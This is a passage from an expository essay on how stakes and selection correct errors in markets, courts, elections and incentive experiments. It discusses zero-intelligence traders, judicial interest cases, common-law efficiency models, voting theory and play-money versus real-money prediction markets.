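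Without the rule, the buyer at 2 may bid 9, and the seller at 9 may accept 3. Given enough time, all ten will trade, and the total gain will be 5 (a total value of 30 minus a total cost of 25), a third of what was possible. The rule alone doesn't prevent that outcome. If the buyer at 10 traded with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down, nobody would lose and the total gain would again be 5. The auction makes such pairings unlikely because it gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask.

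Efficiency depends heavily on cancelling the old offers after each trade. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, repeated the experiment with 200 constrained programs in each of 500 runs. Average efficiency was 91% with cancellation, but just under 50% when offers stayed in place until accepted. The best run without cancellation was less efficient than the worst run with it. Cancellation lets a program that has made a hopeless bid try again instead of being stuck with its first attempt. They also found that cancelling only some of the offers works well. They note that an efficient market may still treat a particular trader badly, since a random price can give nearly all of the gain to the other side.

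### The limit was not a budget

Gode and Sunder called their no-loss rule a budget constraint and regarded it as part of the discipline a market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that this is a mistake. The plumber in the second-price auction valued a van at $8,000. If she has $20,000 in the bank, her budget lets her bid up to $20,000, but Gode and Sunder's rule stops her at $8,000. No market organiser could enforce the lower limit, because he would have to find out what the van was worth to her and confiscate the rest of her money. Gjerstad and Shachat prove that the rule is equivalent to individual rationality, the condition that a trader never attempts a trade that would leave her worse off. Since the programs did well with the rule and badly without it, some restriction on the traders' behaviour must be essential.

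The programs have no motives, so someone who knew the value of each unit had to write the rule into them. An employer who knows that a van is worth $8,000 to her can impose the same kind of rule on a human buyer or a program by forbidding any bid above $8,000. The limit prevents overbidding as a motive would, but it comes from the employer rather than the market.

Unlike the no-loss rule, a real budget allows overbidding but removes those who do too much of it. Tubaro cites an auction experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which people could bid more than a unit was worth to them. Each began with a sum of money, the experimenters subtracted losses from it, and anyone whose balance reached zero had to stop bidding. The no-loss rule prevents the error beforehand, so no program ever gets a bad result that could change anything later.

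Tubaro agrees that the constraint isn't a budget and finds a second assumption that makes the programs more rational than their name suggests. A trader with several units had to buy the one it valued most first, or sell the cheapest first. She compares this with an example from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. A man uses his first water for personal needs, the next for scrubbing the house and the last for a fountain, so if the price rises, he gives up the fountain first. The experimenters imposed this order on the programs, so each has the downward-sloping demand that Becker could derive only on average. On her reading, the programs improve their position with every trade but don't maximise anything, which places them somewhere between full rationality and none.

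Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already proved in 1975 that random proposals lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, provided that people propose only trades that don't hurt them. Gjerstad and Shachat regard the 1993 result as a special case of this theorem. The 1993 result is still interesting because it shows how little a trader needs beyond avoiding losses.

Gode and Sunder's claim that prices moved towards the level at which supply equals demand is weaker. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely prices varied within a trading period and found a median standard deviation of 8.53 for the constrained programs, against 1.70 for people. The figure was 1.74 for a program that estimated from past offers which prices others would accept and then chose the most profitable one. The range of prices tends to narrow during a period of random trading, because the traders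 with the most to gain usually leave early. But the next period begins with the same wide range, since the programs have learned nothing. Gjerstad and Shachat compare this to a grain exchange where wheat sells for $624 at 9:35, $371 ten minutes later and $736 after that, with similar swings every day.

### Where the values came from

Efficiency in these experiments is measured against numbers that the experimenter assigned to the traders. The experimenter pays human traders cash based on their numbers, while for programs the numbers only limit which offers they can make. In both cases the preferences come from outside the market, and nothing in the market can check them.

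Suppose someone enters the last buyer's value in the small market as 10 when the unit is worth only 2 to the person who will receive it. According to the entered values, the best outcome is for the two buyers marked 10 and the buyer at 8 to trade with the sellers at 5, 3 and 1, for a gain of 19. The market can reach that outcome and score 100% efficiency, but the true gain is 10 + 2 + 8 − 9 = 11, whereas correct values would have allowed 15. Neither the prices nor the volume of trade reveals the mistake. The person who received the unit could expose it by complaining or by going bankrupt after enough bad purchases, but the experiment allows neither.

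### What selection needs

Of these models, only those of firms rely on selection. Becker's shopper has the same 100 to spend every week, and Gode and Sunder's programs start over each period. Selection has its own requirements, which a simple calculation illustrates.

Suppose that careful firms hold a tenth of an industry's capital and careless firms hold the rest. The careful firms' capital grows by 5% a year, the careless firms' capital shrinks by 5%, and no firm changes its methods. After 22 years the careful firms hold half of the capital, and after 44 years they hold nine tenths. If the rates are 1%, they take about 110 years to reach half, by which time the careful method may no longer be the right one. If a government covers the careless firms' losses every year, their share hardly falls. And if no firm was careful at the start, all of them shrink and the careful share stays at zero.

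Selection depends on variety among choosers, losses that reduce what they control, and enough time. Losses of play money can suffice, because a trader who loses tokens has fewer left to bet. But the losses must be large compared with what the chooser holds, so selection barely affects a customer who buys one stale loaf. Choosers must also keep their habits long enough for differences in their results to build up. The economist Sidney Winter criticised Alchian on this point, arguing that other firms can't learn what to do from a firm that succeeds without knowing why.

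The requirement of time is hardest to meet when disasters are rare. Taleb and Sandis's fund manager could look successful for decades before his strategy failed. Suppose reckless and careful firms start with equal capital, and the reckless ones grow by 5% a year and the careful ones by 3%. Each year there is a 1% chance of a crash that ruins every reckless firm. There is an 82% chance of no crash in 20 years, in which case the reckless firms would hold nearly 60% of the capital. Imitation would raise their share further, because firms copy whatever seems to work, as Alchian expected.

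The crash removes the reckless firms, but like the fund manager they can lose only what they own, and other people bear the rest of the damage, which may be most of it. This would be a problem even if the firms failed one at a time, so that selection could act steadily. Reckless firms as a group would then grow by almost 4% a year, even with 1% of them failing, and would still outgrow the careful firms. Selection by profit would favour them indefinitely, because most of the harm never appears in their accounts.

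A long record of success is weak evidence of good judgement. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost that lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if their heirs kept playing. Someone who saw only these pairs might look for an explanation other than chance.

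Correction breaks down much sooner when the choosers are nearly identical. Suppose the travellers leaving Chicago have ten roads to choose from, only one of which has petrol. If 1,000 drivers choose independently, it is practically certain that some of them will find the petrol. If they all follow the same randomly chosen map, there is a 90% chance that none of them will. Similarly, when 10,000 of Becker's shoppers choose independently, their errors average out, but if they all make the same random draw, the crowd is as erratic as one shopper. There is then a one in four chance that total purchases of bread will rise when its price doubles. This case deserves serious attention because language model traders show little variety.

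Replacing the losers doesn't help if their replacements use the same map. Selection could start again if somebody introduced a few different maps. These need not be better on average, as long as at least one leads to petrol. Even without a new map, a driver who watches his fuel gauge and wants to arrive can turn back while he still has petrol, even if everyone around him has made the same mistake.

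## Models of courts and elections, where the deciders have little at stake

A driver who ignores his fuel gauge will be stranded himself, but a trial judge who decides who must pay for a fire pays nothing whichever way she rules. A voter lives under whichever government wins, but her own ballot almost never decides the election. Because neither the judge nor the voter bears much of the consequences of her own choice, economists and lawyers who try to explain how courts and elections correct mistakes mostly look for someone else with a stake, such as the litigant who keeps appealing or the politician who wants to keep her job.

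### Twelve dollars for a conviction

Courts try to ensure that judges have no personal stake in their verdicts. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, tried liquor cases without a jury. He could try people arrested anywhere in the county, which had more than half a million residents. He fined a man named Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol and collected $12 in costs for himself, which he would not have received if he had acquitted him. Over about eight months of 1923, he made $696.35 this way, on top of his salary.

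The Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12, but held that a trial is unfair if it offers a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge". The mayor also had a less personal interest in convicting, because half of each fine went to the village, whose finances he managed. When a majority of the voters petitioned against the liquor court, he replied that he would keep it open if the village needed the money. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to another Ohio mayor, who took no fees himself but whose court raised much of his village's revenue. *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) extended it to a judge who might merely feel grateful. He had refused to step aside from a case involving a company whose chief executive had spent heavily to help elect him.

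The mayor's stake was a problem because it depended on the verdict. If the village had paid him $12 for every trial, he would have had no reason to prefer a conviction. A stake in deciding correctly would be better still, but someone would have to know which decisions were correct. In *Adjudication as a Private Good*, Landes and Posner (1978) consider paying judges for the quality of their work and conclude that nobody could measure that quality.

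Landes and Posner also describe a market that would partly solve this problem. If both sides must agree on a judge, one with a reputation for bias gets no work, because one side will always refuse him. Commercial arbitrators earn fees on roughly these terms, so they have a stake in seeming fair to both sides. But Landes and Posner argue that the same market would produce poor rules. If the best rule were that aircraft owners must pay for any damage from sonic booms, a private judge who announced it would never hear another such case, since no aircraft owner would agree to appear before him. Public judges who are paid by the case have an incentive to write confusing opinions, because these lead to more disputes. A flat salary removes that incentive, but it also leaves a judge with no financial reason to decide well.

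### The parties must have something to lose

American federal courts apply nearly the opposite rule to the people who bring cases. A plaintiff needs "standing", which roughly means that the dispute must affect her personally. Justia's *Substantial Interest*, a legal commentary, explains that the test concerns the person asking to be heard rather than the issue she raises. The reason usually given comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1962 decision in *Baker v. Carr*. Tennessee had not redrawn its electoral districts since 1901, and voters from areas that had grown since then complained that their votes counted for less. The Court let them sue because they had a personal stake, which it thought would ensure the "concrete adverseness which sharpens the presentation of issues".

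The judge sees only what the parties show her, so she depends on people who will search for documents and find weaknesses in the other side's account. The earlier model of effort implies that they will search harder if they receive a larger share of the result. If the judge listens to them, she can then decide well without having a stake in the case.

The parties' stakes give them a reason to win, but not necessarily to inform the judge. Each will hide what hurts its case, and the court relies on the other side to find it. That works badly if one side has much more to lose or to spend. The standing rule also excludes people who care about a case but have no stake in it. A nurse who is outraged by how a care home treats strangers may know the facts better than anyone, but her outrage alone would not give her standing.

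### Bad rules that keep returning to court

Judges can decide individual cases fairly and still make bad law. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges make many of the rules themselves, because their decisions serve as precedents for later cases. Two papers published in 1977, Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* and George Priest's *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules*, explained how those rules might improve even if judges didn't care about improving them. "Efficient" here means only that a rule keeps the total cost to everyone as low as possible, so an efficient rule may still be unfair.

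Suppose sparks from a railway start fires that cost a neighbouring farm 1,000 a year. The railway could prevent them by fitting guards that cost 600 a year, but the law does not make it pay for fires, so it fits none. If the two could easily bargain, the farm could pay the railway 800 a year to fit the guards, and both would be better off without a change in the law. The models apply where such a bargain is too difficult, so a settlement covers only the fire in dispute and leaves the law unchanged.

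After one fire, the farm asks a court to change the rule. Each side would pay 200 for a trial, and both think the farm has a 20% chance of winning. Counting ten years ahead and ignoring interest, a new rule is worth 10,000 to the farm and would cost the railway 6,000. Damages for the present fire can be left out, because the farm would gain exactly what the railway lost. The farm therefore expects to gain

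0.2 × 10,000 − 200 = 1,800

from a trial, and the railway expects to lose

0.2 × 6,000 + 200 = 1,400.

The farm won't drop the case for less than 1,800 and the railway won't offer more than 1,400, so they go to court.

Now suppose the law already makes the railway pay, and the railway wants to overturn that rule. The railway expects to gain 0.2 × 6,000 − 200 = 1,000 from a trial, while the farm expects to lose 0.2 × 10,000 + 200 = 2,200. The farm would give up, say, 1,500 of its claim to avoid the trial, and the railway would accept. They settle, and the good rule survives because no judge can change it without a trial.

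Litigation can favor good rules even if judges have no insight. Suppose judges overturn one in every five rules that come before them, without considering the merits. A bad rule that comes to court every year lasts five years on average, while a good rule that comes to court every five years lasts 25. If the law alternates between these two rules, it has the good one about five sixths of the time. This process removes rules, while the judges keep their jobs. But the litigants must have enough at stake to motivate them, or nobody would bring the bad rule back to court.

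In Rubin's version, the parties must also expect more disputes of the same kind, while Priest's parties care only about the present case. Priest argues that bad rules make disputes larger, and that people take larger disputes to court more often. Suppose the farm thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, the railway thinks the farm's chance is 50%, and a trial would cost each side 200. If the fire did 5,000 of damage, the farm expects to gain 2,800 from a trial and the railway expects to lose 2,700, so they can't agree on a settlement. If spark guards had kept the damage down to 2,000, the farm would expect to gain 1,000 and the railway to lose 1,200, so they would settle.

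### Losing can make a bad rule stronger

The farm in Rubin's example can lose its case and try again next year with the same chance of success. Landes and Posner thought this was unrealistic, because a defeat adds another precedent against the farm. In their model, each decision moves the law a little in one direction or the other.

Suppose a win for the farm would eventually save the two sides 2,000 between them, and a loss would cost them 2,000. If the farm has a 20% chance of winning, a trial is worth 0.2 × 2,000 − 0.8 × 2,000, or minus 1,200, to them on average, so they would rather settle. If the law already favours the farm and its chance is 80%, a trial is worth plus 1,200, which is more than it costs. In this model people mostly litigate good rules, which grow stronger, and leave bad ones alone. Landes and Posner think that adding precedent to Priest's model reverses its result. If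 bad rules come to court more often, and judges usually follow them, the extra cases strengthen those rules.

Which view is right depends on whether courts change rules suddenly or gradually. If a single decision can sweep away a rule, as a supreme court's sometimes can, Rubin's calculation is about right. Landes and Posner's account fits a lower court that has a hundred earlier decisions to consider. Their earlier work on citations suggested that precedents lose only 4–5% of their value each year, which favours gradual change. Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, concedes that the evolutionary models failed to explain why the common law would be efficient, and that perhaps it isn't. He still thinks it was right to consider litigants' motives, because judges can decide only the cases that reach them. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, examined decisions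 in one area of American construction law and found that they did not converge on good rules.

### Who can afford to keep suing

The farm had good reason to sue because it suffered the whole loss. Suppose instead that the fires do 1 of damage a year to each of 1,000 gardens. The total is still 1,000 a year, but each gardener would gain only 10 over ten years from a better rule, and a trial costs 200, so nobody sues. If the law favoured the gardeners, however, the railway would still gain 6,000 by overturning it. The law could therefore come to favour the railway even though its gain is smaller than the gardeners' combined loss.

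Jack Hirshleifer made the general point in 1982 that the law may come to favour whichever side can more easily organise and pay for lawsuits, whether or not that side's preferred rule is efficient. Rubin calls this perhaps the most useful criticism of these models. He accepted it in *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982), where he argued that interest groups can use courts much as they use legislatures, and that the older common law looked efficient because it developed when such groups were expensive to organise. The gardeners' problem does have remedies. An insurer that covered all 1,000 gardens would bear the whole loss and have the same reason to sue as the farm, or a lawyer could combine the gardeners' claims into one action.

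Repeat litigants can also choose which cases produce precedents, an advantage Marc Galanter described in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). If a gardener with an unusually strong case claims 2,000, the railway might pay her 3,000 to settle. She wants compensation for her garden, but she has no more fires to worry about and so no stake in the rule, and she takes the money. The railway can then go to trial against someone with a weaker case.

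Judges may also have leanings. In the earlier example they overturned good and bad rules equally often. If they overturn a good rule in one case out of five but a bad one in only one out of 25, each lasts 25 years on average, and the extra litigation against bad rules no longer helps. Richard Posner argued that judges are so well insulated from outside pressure that little except efficiency is left to guide them. Rubin reports that economists found this unconvincing, since it relies on judges happening to like efficiency. Judges also aren't completely insulated, because they can have a considerable stake in their next job even when they have none in the case. Rubin cites a study by Mark Cohen, who found that federal judges who upheld a new sentencing commission, as the Justice Department wanted, were more likely to win promotion.

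### What a vote is worth to the voter

If the winning party doubles a voter's taxes, she has to pay them, but her one ballot changes the outcome only if the election would otherwise be tied or one vote from a tie.

In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need the state to win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In a few closely fought states, such as New Mexico, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

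If a voter would gain $10,000 from her candidate's victory and has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth about 0.02 cents to her. In New Mexico, where her vote is more likely to be decisive, it would be worth a tenth of a cent. No plausible personal gain would justify walking to the polling station, let alone spending an evening reading about monetary policy.

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs concluded that voters will often choose to remain ignorant. As with Becker's random shoppers, this may not matter much if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a million people vote, and only 10,000 know which candidate is better. If the other 990,000 toss coins, their votes will usually favour one candidate by only about 1,000, so the 10,000 informed votes make the better candidate practically certain to win. But if the uninformed voters lean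 51 to 49 towards the worse candidate, they give him a lead of 19,800, which outweighs the informed votes and makes him practically certain to win.

### Cheering, and comfortable beliefs

One of two well-known explanations of why voters' errors might point the same way comes from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's *Democracy and Decision* (1993). It compares voters to fans at a match, who cheer because they enjoy showing whose side they are on, not because they expect to change the score. Suppose a voter gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from supporting a proud but pointless trade war that will cost her $10,000. If the choice were hers alone, she would refuse. In an election, her vote is so unlikely to decide the result that its expected cost to her is 0.02 cents, so she votes for the trade war. If other voters do the same, the country gets a policy that each of them would have rejected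 alone.

People can vote expressively and still vote well. Someone who enjoys supporting help for the poor may vote to give them more than she would give of her own money. Brennan and Lomasky infer only that a vote is poor evidence of what the voter would choose if the decision were hers alone.

Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) assumes that people find some beliefs pleasant, such as the belief that a trade war will make everyone richer, and keep them when they lose little by doing so. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. A shopkeeper who likes to think that foreign goods are worthless might lose $3,000 a year by refusing to stock them, so he has a reason to think again. He loses almost nothing by voting on the same belief. Many people find the same beliefs pleasant, so their errors are not random, unlike the errors that come from ignorance in Downs's model.

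Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey in which the American public disagreed with economists about trade, immigration and other subjects, even after he adjusted for income and similar differences. If one trusts the economists, the survey suggests that people's errors can lean in the same direction. It doesn't show that people made those errors because they had little at stake. Bennett and Friedman (2008), in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, argue that the public is mistaken without having chosen to be. If they are right, a larger stake would help only as far as it led people to look for better information and recognise it. A voter can't observe what would have happened under the other party, so even a strongly motivated one might never discover her error.

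### A voter who cares about strangers

The 0.02 cents counts only what the voter gets for herself. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, a total of $30 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of producing that is worth $500. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at one cent of her own would value that chance at $5, 30,000 times her private stake. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) make this argument in *Voting as a Rational Choice*. It does not weaken as the country grows, they point out, because in an electorate twice the size a vote is roughly half as likely to be decisive but affects twice as many people.

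In the earlier model of effort, the chooser gave weight *m* to her own money and *a* to what the bearer kept. A voter's own share is so small that her effort depends almost entirely on *a*. A very small *a* may be enough to get her to the polls but not to make her study the candidates. If she has a 60% chance of picking the better one, her vote is worth 60% of $500 minus 40% of $500, or $100, to others. If reading for several evenings would raise her chance to 70%, her vote would be worth $200. The extra $100 is worth $1 to her if she values a stranger's dollar at one cent, or $10 if she values it at ten cents, so only a fairly generous person would do the reading.

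Caplan could accept nearly all of this. He agrees that voters mostly try to choose what is good for the country, but he sees this as part of the problem, because people who sincerely want to help will work hard for harmful policies. Caring about the country gives voters a motive to choose well, but not the knowledge of which policies work.

### Politicians who fear removal

John Ferejohn's *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986) requires much less of voters. They keep the politician if things went well enough and otherwise dismiss her, without comparing programmes or predicting anything. This is close to Popper's view of elections, but Ferejohn also works out how much effort the threat of dismissal can produce.

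In a simplified version of the model, a politician first sees how lucky the times are, as a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. She then chooses her effort, and the result is effort multiplied by luck. Voters see the result but not the luck or the effort. Each unit of effort costs her 1, and another term is worth 100 to her. If voters demand a result of K, she needs to make an effort of K divided by luck, and she will do so only if that is no more than 100. Otherwise she does nothing and accepts defeat. She therefore meets the demand with probability 1 − K/100, and the voters' average result is

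K × (1 − K/100).

Voters' average payoff is highest at K = 50, where it is 25. They also dismiss the politician half the time, though any other politician would have done the same in her place.

The voters need not set their demand precisely. A demand of 40 or 60 still gives an average of 24, though a demand of 10 or 90 gives only 9. The value the politician puts on office matters more. If another term is worth 200 to her, voters can demand 100 and get 50 on average, and if it is worth nothing to her, they get nothing. The voters' attention matters too. Suppose half of all elections are decided by something the politician can't affect. Meeting the demand then raises her chance of staying by only 50 percentage points, so meeting it is worth 50 to her, and the best the voters can get is an average of 12.5. Whether real voters reward and punish the right things must also be checked against the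 records.

In Ferejohn's model, politicians are all alike, so replacing one does no good in itself. Elections improve government only because politicians fear being replaced, which is a motivating stake in the full sense. Voters can carry out the threat because they have no reason to prefer one politician to another. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (James Fearon, 1999) shows that the threat weakens if politicians differ even slightly in honesty or skill. A sensible voter will then choose the one who seems likely to do better next time, and may keep an incumbent who was lazy this time. Elections could still improve government by selecting better people, even if those people didn't fear dismissal.

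Ferejohn also found that voters can lose control of a politician by focusing too much on what she does for them. Suppose there are three equal regions, each judging her by what she does for that region, and she needs the support of two. She can ignore the most demanding one. That region then does better to ask for less, which leaves another as the most demanding, and they undercut each other until she can satisfy two of them with almost no effort. If all three judge her by the national result, she can't play them off against one another.

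## Experiments on people that compare real stakes with none

In a model, the modeller decides how strongly people respond to a stake. To see how real people respond, researchers have given some a stake and others none. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts on future events, such as one that pays $100 if a team wins on Sunday and nothing if it loses. If that contract trades at $65, the traders as a group give the team about a 65% chance of winning. Some of these markets use real money and others use play money, so researchers can compare how well the two kinds predict the same events.

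### A season of American football

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two exchanges over 14 weeks of the 2003 American football season. On TradeSports, traders deposited their own money. On NewsFutures, traders joined for free and received a little play money. For each of 208 games, the researchers recorded each exchange's last price before noon on game day.

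A market's error on each game was the probability it had given to the losing team. If the favourite stood at 65% and won, the error was 0.35, and if it lost, the error was 0.65. Someone who said 50% every time would have an average error of 0.5. TradeSports averaged 0.439 and NewsFutures 0.436, and the difference was not statistically significant on this measure or on three others.

Prices on the two exchanges differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, so their average errors couldn't have differed by more than 0.034, whatever the results of the games. But each exchange's prices apparently reflected some information that the other's didn't. If the recorded prices were still on offer, someone who used the NewsFutures price to decide whether to buy or sell on TradeSports would have made 4.8%, and someone who used the TradeSports price to trade on NewsFutures would have made 8.0%.

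The lead author, Emile Servan-Schreiber, had an interest in the result as co-founder and chief executive of NewsFutures. But his co-author Justin Wolfers had bet him a bottle of wine that the other exchange would predict better, as Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls in a newspaper column, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*. The error figures are also simple arithmetic on prices and football results, so the conflict of interest matters more for his conclusions than for the figures. In the column, he writes that money "did not matter at all". The 2004 paper was more careful, noting that fans study football for its own sake and that large betting markets already give people a reason to dig up information.

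The NewsFutures traders also had something at stake. The richest could spend their play money at monthly auctions for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and many traders probably cared about their standing. Their balances were also limited. A trader who lost nearly everything received only a small top-up, while some successful traders had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting sum. NewsFutures therefore removed the financial loss but kept the limit on spending, which can have some of the same effects as a motive. The study doesn't show how well a market would predict if its traders had unlimited play money and didn't care about the score.

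### Why play money might do as well

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money motivates traders to do research, such as finding out whether a quarterback's shoulder has healed. But it also gives richer traders more influence on prices, and their wealth may come from an inheritance or an unrelated career. On a play-money exchange, traders can become rich only by forecasting well, so those with the most influence have a record of accuracy.

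The second effect is a form of selection, but the football data can't separate it from the first. They show only that the combined result was about the same on both exchanges. The researchers presented their account as speculation.

The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a free online contest, where 1,947 people gave a probability for each game. The contest used a quadratic scoring rule. If a contestant gives probability *q* to the team that eventually loses, her score for the game is

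100 − 400*q*².

A contestant always maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she gives her team a 90% chance of winning, she earns 96 points if it wins and loses 224 if it doesn't. At 60% she earns 36 or loses 44, and at 50% her score is zero either way. If she thinks the chance is 60% and says so, her expected score is 0.6 × 36 − 0.4 × 44, or 4 points. If she says 70% instead, her expected score is zero, and if she says 90%, she can expect to lose 32 points.

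The rule is incentive compatible, like the second-price auction, and it works with points that nobody can spend, as long as she wants a high average score. A contestant who cares only about finishing first, and is well behind with a week to go, may do better to exaggerate.

After 14 weeks NewsFutures was in 11th place and TradeSports in 12th. The plain average of all the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th, with an average error of 0.443. That average involved no market and no money at risk, yet it was nearly as accurate as either exchange. Because the sport is so hard to predict, a financial stake may have had little room to improve the forecasts.

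### Outside team sports

Real money has done better in other comparisons. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, describe a follow-up by Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) that covered a wider range of events. Rosenbloom and Notz also found no significant difference for team sports (baseball, basketball and hockey). But real-money markets were significantly more accurate in predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and in predicting a small mixed group of events that included tennis, golf and politics.

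Rosenbloom and Notz offered two explanations. The first is that traders on either kind of exchange can copy the odds that bookmakers publish on team sports, but where there are no such odds, people with relevant knowledge will trade on the market that pays for it. This seems right for the Dow, but less so for tennis and golf, since bookmakers take bets on those too. The second is that losing traders on a real-money exchange eventually run out of money and leave, while those on a play-money exchange stay.

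The second explanation also depends on selection, but it nearly reverses the argument for play money. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought play money gave more weight to good forecasters, whereas Rosenbloom and Notz thought it failed to remove bad ones. Both could have been true on NewsFutures, because the top-ups kept losers in the market but with so little play money that they probably couldn't move prices much.

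Gruca and colleagues tested these ideas on films. They compared forecasts of the takings of 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, using the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange and the real-money Iowa Electronic Market. They found no significant difference. The errors they list for each film average about 31% for play money and 41% for real money, but 19 films are too few to show that a gap of this size is more than luck.

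The Iowa stakes were also small. No account could exceed $500, and in nine of the markets all the traders were business students who received $5 or $10 to trade with as part of a course. They could add their own money, but those who lost only what they were given were no poorer than before. Iowa traders could also have looked up the Hollywood prices, which were public. For these reasons, the comparison is a weak test of what people do when they risk their own savings.

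If play money gradually moves to the best forecasters, a play-money exchange should become more accurate over time. Gruca and colleagues tested this on more than 500 films on the Hollywood exchange from 1999 to 2002 and found no significant improvement. They suggest this was because less knowledgeable traders kept joining. That may be true, but the results still do not directly support the idea that accuracy improves as play money moves to better forecasters.

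All these studies compare two separate exchanges, which may attract different people and define events differently. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) avoided part of this problem by studying iPredict, a single exchange that offered both real-money and play-money contracts. Across 44,169 trading observations, play-money contracts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among contracts on the same events, real-money contracts were significantly more accurate.

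These two results can both be true if the play-money contracts covered easier questions. Suppose real money has an average error of 0.18 on easy questions and 0.42 on hard ones, while play money has errors of 0.20 and 0.45. Real money is more accurate on both, but if 70% of the play-money contracts and only 30% of the real-money contracts are on easy questions, play money's overall error is 0.275 and real money's is 0.348. Comparing matched events is therefore a better way to measure the effect of money, and in that comparison on iPredict, real money did better.

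Servan-Schreiber argues the opposite in his column, citing Hypermind, a play-money market that he now runs and that pays $5,000 a year in prizes. He reports that it was 16% more accurate than the real-money market PredictIt, and 17% more accurate than Betfair, on four political upsets of 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Donald Trump's election. But four events is a very small sample, and a market that simply gave long shots higher probabilities than its rivals did would look more accurate on a set of upsets.

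The most plausible explanation for the differing findings is that real money makes people work harder, and harder work improves a forecast only when there is something to discover that isn't already public. In football, injury reports and bookmakers' odds are available to everyone, so a trader who works harder learns little that is new. There may have been more to find out about the Dow and the matched contracts on iPredict. The film results fit less well, but the stakes there were a few dollars and the Hollywood prices were themselves a public forecast. This explanation is still partly a guess, because none of these comparisons deliberately varied how hard the information was to get.

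### Paid and unpaid subjects

Prediction markets attract volunteers who like forecasting, but in a laboratory experiment the experimenter can decide who gets paid for doing well. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared no payment for performance with low or high payment. The most common result was no effect on average performance.

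Payment helped most where people could do better simply by trying harder. In one of these studies, accounting subjects tried to remember a list of 28 controls that a firm might use to prevent errors and fraud. Those who earned ten cents an item, with a bonus for the top five, spent about three minutes longer on the task and recalled 12.0 items on average, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. The extra effort helped much less when they only had to recognise the items on a longer list, where the scores were 16.3 for those paid per item and 15.8 for those on a flat fee.

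In other tasks, extra effort didn't help or made performance worse. Real money didn't improve people's bids in a puzzle about buying a company, because hardly anyone could work out the right bid. In another study, people predicted which students would win honours and had a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid subjects mostly used it and got 66% right. Subjects who earned ten cents for each correct answer tended to abandon it for their own judgement, and got 63% right. In one experiment, severe penalties for inaccurate forecasts lowered people's overall performance because they led people to try more strategies.

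Market experiments bear more directly on corrective feedback. Vernon Smith, whose trading experiments Gode and Sunder later repeated with random programs, became convinced that money mattered because prices in his double auctions settled sharply only when he paid the traders. A later study by Jamal and Sunder found that pay made prices less erratic among inexperienced traders but had little effect on experienced ones. Camerer and Hogarth conclude that in trading, bargaining and gambling experiments, higher pay rarely changes the average result but often reduces the variation between people. This consistency can matter a good deal in a market, where one careless trader may distort the price for everyone.

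Going from no pay to a little pay made a difference more often than going from a little to a lot. This agrees with the earlier model of effort, in which the first part of a stake was worth more than the last. Experience could also replace money. Camerer and Hogarth roughly estimate that one session of practice improved performance about as much as at least tripling the pay. They think money and feedback probably reinforce each other, since a stake does little for someone who never learns how her last decision turned out.

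Some studies found that real stakes changed what people chose in tasks that had no correct answer. When subjects were asked whether they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator, 31% said yes, but only 9% bought when they had to pay. People dividing money between themselves and a stranger were also more generous when the money was imaginary. Real stakes can therefore make choices better evidence of what people want, which is a separate benefit from making people more careful.

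The review has two weaknesses. Camerer and Hogarth included the studies they happened to know, plus everything relevant from four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998, and they counted results instead of combining them statistically. Small experiments often miss real effects, so many findings of "no difference" could hide a modest benefit. But their evidence is enough to reject the view that people always decide better with money at stake.

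### Votes that might not count

Experimenters can reduce a voter's stake by making her vote less likely to decide the result, while keeping the sums of money on offer the same. They have mostly used this method to test expressive voting, Brennan and Lomasky's idea that people vote to express support, much as fans cheer.

The tests go back to a thought experiment by the economist Gordon Tullock. A man who would never give $100 to charity might vote to tax everyone in his group $100 and give the money away. If his vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the outcome, voting yes costs him $1 on average. If expressive voting is common, more people should vote for the donation as the chance of deciding the outcome falls.

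Tyran and Wagner surveyed the laboratory tests in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (2016) and found two studies that clearly support the prediction, three that support it weakly and four that don't.

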